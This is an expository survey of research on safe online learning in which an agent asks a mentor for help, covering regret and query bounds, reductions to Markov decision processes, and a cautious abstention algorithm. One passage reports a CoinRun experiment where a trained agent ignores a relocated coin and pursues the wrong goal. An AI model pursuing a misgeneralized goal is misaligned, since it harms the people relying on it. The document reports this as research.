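The algorithm first replaces the class of policies, which may be infinite, with a finite list that approximates it. It gives every policy on the list the same starting weight. Let n be the number of dimensions of the input (one, for the car) and let ε be a small number that the designer sets. Each round then has up to three steps:

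1. With probability 1/√(εT), the learner asks the mentor, whatever the input is. It takes the mentor's action and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
3. The learner searches its stored answers for the nearest input at which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is more than ε^(1/n) away, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. If not, it takes the proposed action.

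The first two steps are Hedge, except that it updates its weights only after a random query instead of after every round.

The third step compares the input only with earlier inputs for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the mentor braked at a gap of 0.300, the car has good evidence that braking is safe at 0.301 but no evidence about holding speed there. The comparison relies on local generalization, the assumption that taking the mentor's action for a similar input lowers the survival probability by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

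### Mistakes times cost

A round is a mistake if Hedge proposes an action that the mentor would not have taken. In every other round, the learner does what the mentor would do. The learner's risk therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most the number of mistakes times the most risk that one mistake can add.

The learner acts without asking only if a stored answer within distance ε^(1/n) supports the action, so a mistake lowers its survival probability by at most L × ε^(1/n). This bound holds from the first round, before Hedge has learned anything.

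The limit on the number of mistakes comes from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024). In expectation, this kind of Hedge makes at most (ln N)/p² more mistakes than the best policy on the list, where N is the number of policies on the list and p is the probability of a random query.

A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Only a fraction p of rounds reveals any losses, so Hedge divides each revealed loss by p to make up for those it does not see. With a learning rate of p², Russo and colleagues' bound for ordinary Hedge then gives

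Hedge's loss ≤ [best policy's loss + (ln N)/p²] ÷ (1 − p).

The learner follows the mentor instead of Hedge in a random fraction p of the rounds, so its expected loss is 1 − p times Hedge's. The two factors cancel, which leaves the stated bound.

With p = 1/√(εT), the term (ln N)/p² equals εT × ln N. Under smoothed inputs, the best policy on the list may itself disagree with the mentor in up to about εT/σ rounds. If we ignore logarithms and constants, the learner makes about εT mistakes, and its regret is at most about

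εT × L × ε^(1/n) = L × T × ε^(1 + 1/n).

### Why the learner does not ask too often

The car makes about pT = √(T/ε) random queries. Its queries about unfamiliar inputs are harder to count because those inputs can lie close together. Hedge may propose holding speed right beside an input at which the mentor braked, and the car then asks again unless the mentor has held speed at another nearby input. The number of these queries therefore cannot be bounded just by counting how many inputs more than ε^(1/n) apart fit into a bounded space.

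Plaut and colleagues solve this by separately counting the queries that follow a wrong proposal. There are no more of these than there are mistakes. Among the queries that follow a right proposal, any two inputs with the same mentor action lie more than ε^(1/n) apart, so the number of such inputs is at most proportional to 1/ε times the nth power of the input set's diameter.

The designer now has to choose ε. For the regret to vanish, ε must shrink faster than T^(−n/(n+1)). For the queries to stay sublinear, it must shrink more slowly than 1/T. Plaut and colleagues choose a value in between, ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Up to constants and logarithms, this gives

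regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)),

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The exponents are the same in the 2024 text and in the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The table applies them to a one-dimensional input with L = 1.

| Rounds | Largest distance for acting alone | Mistakes | Regret | Queries | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0.01 | 10⁵ | 10% |
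| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 1% |

From one row to the next, the number of mistakes grows tenfold, but the loss from each one falls a hundredfold. The learner can use the stricter distance because it is given T in advance. If T isn't given, a standard technique is to restart the algorithm with a doubled horizon each time the old one runs out.

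The constants and logarithms matter. For the car with uniformly distributed gaps and a trillion rounds, the list may hold up to 4.1 billion policies. The proof then bounds the number of mistakes at about 230,000 and the regret at 0.0023. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the car's chance of ever causing a catastrophe is at most 0.23%.

With more than two actions, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take that action. This multiplies the bounds by the number of actions. If every copy outputs no, the published version takes an arbitrary action, and the limit on the loss from a mistake does not cover that case. Asking the mentor instead would fix this. At least one copy must be wrong whenever they all output no, so the extra queries cannot outnumber the copies' mistakes.

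### The price of more dimensions

The bounds are much weaker when the input has many dimensions, because the number of distinct situations grows rapidly with dimension. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 11 points on a line of length 1, but about 26 billion in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. For a trillion rounds and n = 10 dimensions, regret is about 0.27 and the learner asks for help in about 5 × 10¹¹ rounds, roughly half of the total.

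*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* replaces Hedge with any algorithm that predicts the mentor well enough when catastrophe is impossible. The exponents also differ, with regret shrinking as T^(−1/(2n+2)) and queries growing as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| Bounds for 10¹² rounds | Regret, n = 1 | Queries, n = 1 | Regret, n = 10 | Queries, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 0.27 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
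| Follow-up | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 0.28 | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The follow-up also applies the distance check to the final action, so it does not have the gap for many actions. It sets the rate of random queries separately from the familiarity distance, which makes it easy to work out how long a run must be before the guarantee is useful. With k random queries, the number of mistakes is about T/k, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose we want a regret of 0.01 and queries in about 1% of rounds. Random queries in 1% of rounds leave about 100 mistakes, so each may add at most 0.0001 to the regret. With L = 1, the familiarity distance must then be 0.0001, which results in about 10^(4n) queries about unfamiliar inputs. To keep these within 1% of the rounds, T must be at least 10^(4n+2).

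That is a million rounds in one dimension, ten billion in two and 10⁴² in ten. Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough for one dimension but not for two. These figures come from upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer rounds in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Plaut and colleagues point out that the input can be any numerical encoding of the situation. The algorithm does not need to be given L or the encoding, as long as it can measure distances between situations. A compact encoding would help a lot if local generalization still held for it.

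The paper also gives an algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that does not need smoothing. It divides the range of gaps into equal intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval and repeats the answer there. After using an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half. Only intervals that contain the braking point can produce mistakes. With a billion starting intervals and a trillion rounds, the car asks at most 5 billion times and adds a total risk of at most 4 in a million.

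This car can learn from an adversary that would defeat any learner in the standard model. It may make a great many mistakes near the braking point, but local generalization keeps the loss from each one small, whereas the standard model counts every mistake as a full loss. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable when the adversary can choose the inputs exactly.

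### The same guarantee for a sum

The proof adds up the losses from mistakes rather than multiplying survival probabilities, so it bounds additive regret directly. Plaut and colleagues state this as a theorem that the same algorithm has subconstant additive regret, with the same exponent.

The multiplicative results follow from the additive calculation. The learner's overall survival probability falls short of the mentor's by at most the sum of the reductions its mistakes cause in individual rounds, because each round's survival probability is at most 1. The logarithmic bound is larger by a factor of 2/m, where m is the mentor's lowest survival probability in any round. Once the familiarity distance is small enough, the learner's survival probability is at least m/2 in every round, which limits how much a mistake can add to the logarithmic regret. Rounds in which the learner is safer than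 the mentor only reduce its regret, so the bound also covers cases where the general relation between additive and logarithmic regret fails.

The small chance of catastrophe therefore comes from combining Hedge and its random queries with the familiarity check, not from choosing a product over a sum. In the trillion-round run in one dimension, Hedge and its random queries alone would leave about 10,000 mistakes, any of which could be fatal. The familiarity check alone would limit the risk to 10⁻⁸ per round, but that risk could recur in all 10¹² rounds, for a total of up to 10,000. Together they reduce the total to about 0.0001. Both need the mentor's answers, and the check also needs local generalization.

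*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* interprets additive regret as the total amount of irreversible damage. For a surgical robot that stays in use after a patient dies, the additive guarantee limits how many more deaths the robot is expected to cause than the mentor would have caused with the same patients.

The learner never observes payoffs, so its behavior cannot depend on them. A single run therefore satisfies the bounds for every set of survival probabilities consistent with local generalization.

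### How safe the mentor has to be

The theorem limits only the risk that the learner adds to the mentor's. For example, a human driver acting as the mentor might have a one in 100 million risk of a fatal crash per mile. Over a million miles, the mentor's per-mile risks add up to 1%, and in one dimension the learner adds about another 1%. Over a trillion miles, the learner adds only about 0.01%, but the mentor's per-mile risks add up to 10,000, so its chance of survival is almost zero. To have a 99% chance of surviving a trillion rounds, a mentor needs a per-round risk of about 10⁻¹⁴.

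A long run thus makes the learner's added risk small but requires an extremely safe mentor. Plaut and colleagues accept that vanishing regret, measured as a difference, is trivial if the mentor's own chance of survival goes to zero. They answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that their bounds include rates, so one can calculate how quickly the learner becomes unsafe even with a mentor who will eventually fail.

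### Knowing the policy class

The learner must know a class that contains the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues reply that this assumption is standard in online learning, but it does more harm here if it is wrong. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in 0.1% of rounds. An ordinary learner would lose 0.1% of a point per round on average. Over a trillion rounds, the car would make a billion mistakes, each adding at most 10⁻⁸ to its risk, so its total risk could reach 10.

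Computing time is another obstacle, since the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on the list. For the trillion-round car, a class with VC dimension 10 could require a list of about 10⁹⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues describe finding a faster algorithm as an open question.

### Recognizing the unfamiliar and asking about it

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls it unrealistic to assume that the learner can measure similarity perfectly. He reports experiments by Czempin and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when to do so.

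The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Under one of the two best rules, the agent asked when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help if it wandered for a long time. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun. He suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they were built to detect. The theorem's guarantee is useful in such a case only if the learner's measure of distance reflects the change.

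The number of queries may also be too large for a mentor to answer. At one query per second for 2,000 hours a year, a mentor would need about 1,400 years to answer the 10¹⁰ queries in the trillion-round example. Watching every round would take a hundred times as long. The model requires the answer to arrive before the learner has to act, so Plaut recommends that a real agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help comes. He concedes that one supervisor can serve only a limited number of agents, but argues that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision. Because commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, he also studies learners that have nobody to ask.

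## Earning reward as well, and learning without a mentor, 2025 to 2026

A learner that does nothing, like a car that never leaves its garage, can have a product of survival probabilities close to 1, so inaction may seem enough to satisfy any safety guarantee. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) raise this problem in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* and prove that a learner with the right kind of safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor.

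A learner that always stood still would not meet the guarantee, which limits the risk that the learner adds to the mentor's for every set of survival probabilities consistent with local generalization. Standing still would be as safe as the mentor's behavior in a depot but far more deadly on a railway crossing. An algorithm that meets the guarantee has to behave much like the mentor, and therefore earns much of the mentor's reward. Safety alone would not ensure this, because two equally safe policies can earn very different rewards.

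### Decisions with permanent consequences

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states. In each round, the learner sees the current state s and chooses an action a. It earns a reward r(s, a), here between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state drawn from a probability distribution P(s, a). The process is irreversible if the learner cannot undo some of its moves. The reward then accounts for catastrophe without a separate score, because a learner stuck in a state without rewards earns nothing in the remaining rounds.

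In the simplest example, which Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", the first state offers two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every later round, the other to a state with no reward, and the learner can never leave either state. Without outside information the learner can only guess which action to take, but if it has a mentor, it needs to ask only once.

Regret in this setting is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, where both start in the same state and each one's actions determine its own later states. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret includes the difference in their rewards in every later round. The earlier model of catastrophe instead compared the two on the inputs the learner encountered.

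Plaut and colleagues know of two earlier papers that used outside help to limit losses of reward. Maillard and colleagues (2019) proved a bound that, in the worst case, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Kosoy (2019) studied how the loss depends on the weight given to future rewards, but this analysis does not show that the average loss per round goes to zero. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, their result is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for Markov decision processes in general.

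### Three reductions

The journal version, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reaches this result through three reductions, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve another.

The first reduction starts with an ordinary algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and is told the right answer after every round. The new learner asks the mentor with probability k/T in each round, and the ordinary algorithm learns only from those rounds, about k in total. If the ordinary algorithm makes at most R(k) mistakes in k rounds, the new learner makes at most (T/k) × R(k) in T rounds, because a random sample of rounds is representative of the rest.

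This is useful only if the old algorithm is very accurate. If the bound on its mistakes were √k, the bound in the final safety guarantee would not shrink to zero in two or more dimensions. Plaut and colleagues obtain a bound on mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They can do this because the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, so some policy on the learner's list agrees with the mentor almost all the time.

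The second reduction adds the familiarity check, which limits the risk from each mistake to L × ε, where ε is the largest distance at which the learner acts alone. The reduction uses the product of survival probabilities as an intermediate target. It bounds both the product's logarithmic regret and the additive regret of the per-round survival probabilities, and both totals go to zero with suitable settings.

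The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. If the additive regret is at most R for every permitted set of survival probabilities, the regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Plaut and colleagues start from additive regret because the bound on the product also depends on how low the survival probabilities can fall.

### How a small risk becomes a small loss of reward

A simplified argument shows why the third reduction works for the algorithm in the journal version. If the learner and the mentor start in the same state and get the same random outcomes, they stay in the same state as long as the learner copies the mentor. A mistake can put them in different states, but local generalization now also applies to the next state, so the probability of this is at most L × ε per mistake. Once their states differ, the learner may lose all the remaining rewards.

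For a one-dimensional task of a trillion rounds, with L = 1, a policy class of VC dimension 1 and next states spread evenly over the possible range, the journal version's settings give about 10⁹ random queries and an ε of one in a million. Including constants and logarithms, the proof bounds the number of mistakes at about 50,000, so the chance that the learner ever separates from the mentor is at most about 5%. Even if every separation lost all trillion points, the expected loss would be at most about 5 × 10¹⁰ points. The mistakes can lose another 50,000 points, which is negligible. In expectation, the learner therefore earns at most about 0.05 points less per round than the mentor, and it asks for help in about 0.1% of rounds.

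The general proof covers any algorithm that meets the safety guarantee, because the guarantee's "survival probabilities" can be any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy local generalization. Plaut and colleagues first replace them with the rewards. This shows that the learner's actions earn at most R less than the mentor's would have earned in the same states.

They then choose a set of states for each round and replace the survival probability with the chance that an action leads into that set. This shows that the learner's probability of being in any set of states at a given time is at most R below the mentor's. The reward in each round is at most 1, so the learner loses at most R per round from being in worse states, or T × R in total. Adding the loss from its actions gives a bound of (T + 1) × R.

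The total risk has to vanish because of the factor T. If R grew as √T, the bound on lost reward would exceed the T points available. Plaut and colleagues also give an example in which the gap in survival has to vanish. The learner must survive T rounds without reward to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 in each of the next T rounds. Regret is then T times the difference between the mentor's product and the learner's. If the learner's overall survival probability stays one percentage point below the mentor's, the loss is 1% of the available reward, however long the task lasts.

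### The bounds and the changes between versions

The 2025 version included the argument of the third reduction and applied it to the algorithm from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Hanlin Zhu joined as a co-author for the journal version, which added the first two reductions. These two produce a new algorithm. The query bounds are the same as in the results on safety alone. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last two columns are for a trillion rounds in one dimension.

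| Version | Regret in reward | Queries | Regret, n = 1 | Queries, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | T^(2n/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| Journal, 2026 | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |

The new algorithm queries the mentor a tenth as often in this example, but its bound on lost reward is ten times higher. In ten dimensions, the journal version's bound allows the learner to lose about 28% of the maximum reward. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions. They suggest giving the learner a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so that its queries would not have to cover the whole space of situations.

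A more serious difficulty is that local generalization is now a stronger assumption. Suppose a mentor brakes when the gap to the car in front is just under 0.3 and holds speed when it is just over. The earlier model required the two actions to be about equally safe near that point. The new one also requires them to lead to nearly the same distribution of next states, but braking and holding speed soon put the car in different places. Plaut and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail if a state records only physical orientation, but argue that a richer state description can satisfy it.

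It holds if states that call for different actions are at least some distance δ apart, since L = 1/δ is then large enough. But in that case a learner that acted alone only at distances smaller than δ would never make a mistake, so the familiarity check would be enough without the first reduction.

The answer to the inaction objection also depends on the mentor. The theorem allows a mentor who does not maximize reward, and the learner only has to come close to that mentor's total reward. If the mentor keeps the truck in the depot every day, a learner that does the same has no regret.

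### Learning when to abstain

Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without a mentor might learn from bad experiences that stop short of catastrophe, as a person may handle food more carefully after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning.

Liaw and Plaut turn this idea into a bandit problem with two actions. The learner can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit, which means following a policy it acquired earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The score is the sum of the rewards, and regret compares the learner with the better action in each round.

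Each input is a point in n dimensions, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive expected reward at the origin and that this expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The expected loss from committing at distance D is therefore less than L × D. The learner can use this limit on how bad a mistake could be as a partial replacement for the mentor's advice. Committing on a familiar input can be worth trying even if the learner doesn't know whether it is good there.

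The inputs come independently from one unknown distribution. After committing, the learner sees the expected reward plus random noise, but if it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

### Two limits on exploration

The first impossibility result concerns learners that explore without regard to distance. Suppose the distribution of inputs has such heavy tails that the average distance from the origin is infinite, and that committing earns 1 − L × distance. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret, even though its loss in any single run is finite. Many standard bandit algorithms have this flaw because they try every action at least once. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment, or committing with a fixed probability, doesn't help.

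The second result shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the inputs' distance grows with the length of the task. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T. Committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − L × T in the other, and the learner cannot tell which world it is in until it commits. With 10,000 rounds and L = 1, a learner that never commits loses 10,000 points in the first world, while a single commitment loses 9,999 in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, every learner loses at least about 5,000 points on average.

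### The cautious algorithm

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and covers it with a grid of cubes, each with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). It keeps a running average of the rewards from each cube. In each round it follows these rules:

1. If the input lies outside the cubes, abstain.
2. If the cube's average reward is still below zero after adding allowances for noise and for variation within the cube, abstain.
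3. Otherwise, commit and update the average.

Inside the ball, the algorithm commits until it has evidence that committing is harmful. The radius makes it cautious about unfamiliar inputs. For a run of 500,000 rounds the radius is about 13, so with L = 1 no commitment has an expected loss much above 13 points. The radius grows with T because a longer run can absorb larger losses.

The bound on expected regret, up to a constant, is

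(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × Pr(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the size of the noise. The first term covers losses from exploration. The second covers rewards that the learner may miss by abstaining outside the ball, at most 1 point each time. For any fixed distribution, the chance of an input outside a growing ball goes to zero, so regret is sublinear.

The convergence can be very slow. For the standard Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, about 4.8% of inputs lie outside the ball when T is 500,000, and 2.3% still do when T is a trillion. The first term is also weak for short runs. A learner that always abstains loses at most T, but in one dimension the first term exceeds T until about 25 million rounds, even with the constant and L + σ² set to 1.

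The algorithm also requires L, σ² and T as inputs. A doubling method can handle an unknown T, but Liaw and Plaut leave the case of unknown L and σ² open.

### Simulations with rare, distant inputs

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on artificial one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs in each condition. The inputs came from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance from the origin, plus noise with variance 1. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, which applies UCB to a grid without using distance.

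Both the cautious algorithm and Lipschitz UCB1 did well when committing always earned 1. They also did well when the reward fell with distance and the inputs were normally distributed, because distant inputs were rare. But when the reward fell with distance and the inputs had heavy tails, Lipschitz UCB1 did very badly, while the cautious algorithm learned to commit only near the origin.

The size of the possible losses explains this difference. In 500,000 draws from the Cauchy distribution, the largest distance is typically several hundred thousand. Committing on that one input would lose more points than always abstaining, which forgoes about 140,000 points over the whole run.

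Liaw and Plaut describe these tests as basic simulations and say that rigorous experimental validation is beyond the scope of their paper. The tests satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so they do not show how the algorithm performs if distance predicts danger poorly. Liaw and Plaut also found no existing risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a like-for-like comparison.

### An unlimited cost compared with a product

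Additive regret with unlimited losses addresses the inaction objection, because every needless abstention adds to regret. It also distinguishes a loss of 5 points from a loss of 5 million, while the product measures only the chance of catastrophe. The fixed penalty for a truck crash, by contrast, limits how bad an outcome can be.

However, later rewards can make up for any loss. A crash that loses 10,000 points adds 1 point per round to the average loss over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.01 over a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds, T. They suggest Markov decision processes with inescapable states as an alternative.

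The model also handles rare accidents poorly. It assumes that noise has thin tails, so outcomes for a given input seldom stray far from their average. Suppose that driving on an ordinary road earns 1 point, except for a one in a million chance of a crash that loses a million points. Describing that risk as noise would require a σ of about 190,000, which makes the regret bound useless for any realistic run. The model works best when the danger is large but predictable from the input. The product avoids this problem because a one in a million risk becomes a factor of 0.999999.

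Using the logarithm of the survival probability as the reward would not combine the two approaches, although this reward has no lower limit and its sum is the logarithm of the product. Committing could never earn more than 0, but the model requires a positive reward at the origin. The learner also could not observe this reward. Even without these obstacles, a guarantee of sublinear regret would allow the chance of survival to go to zero.
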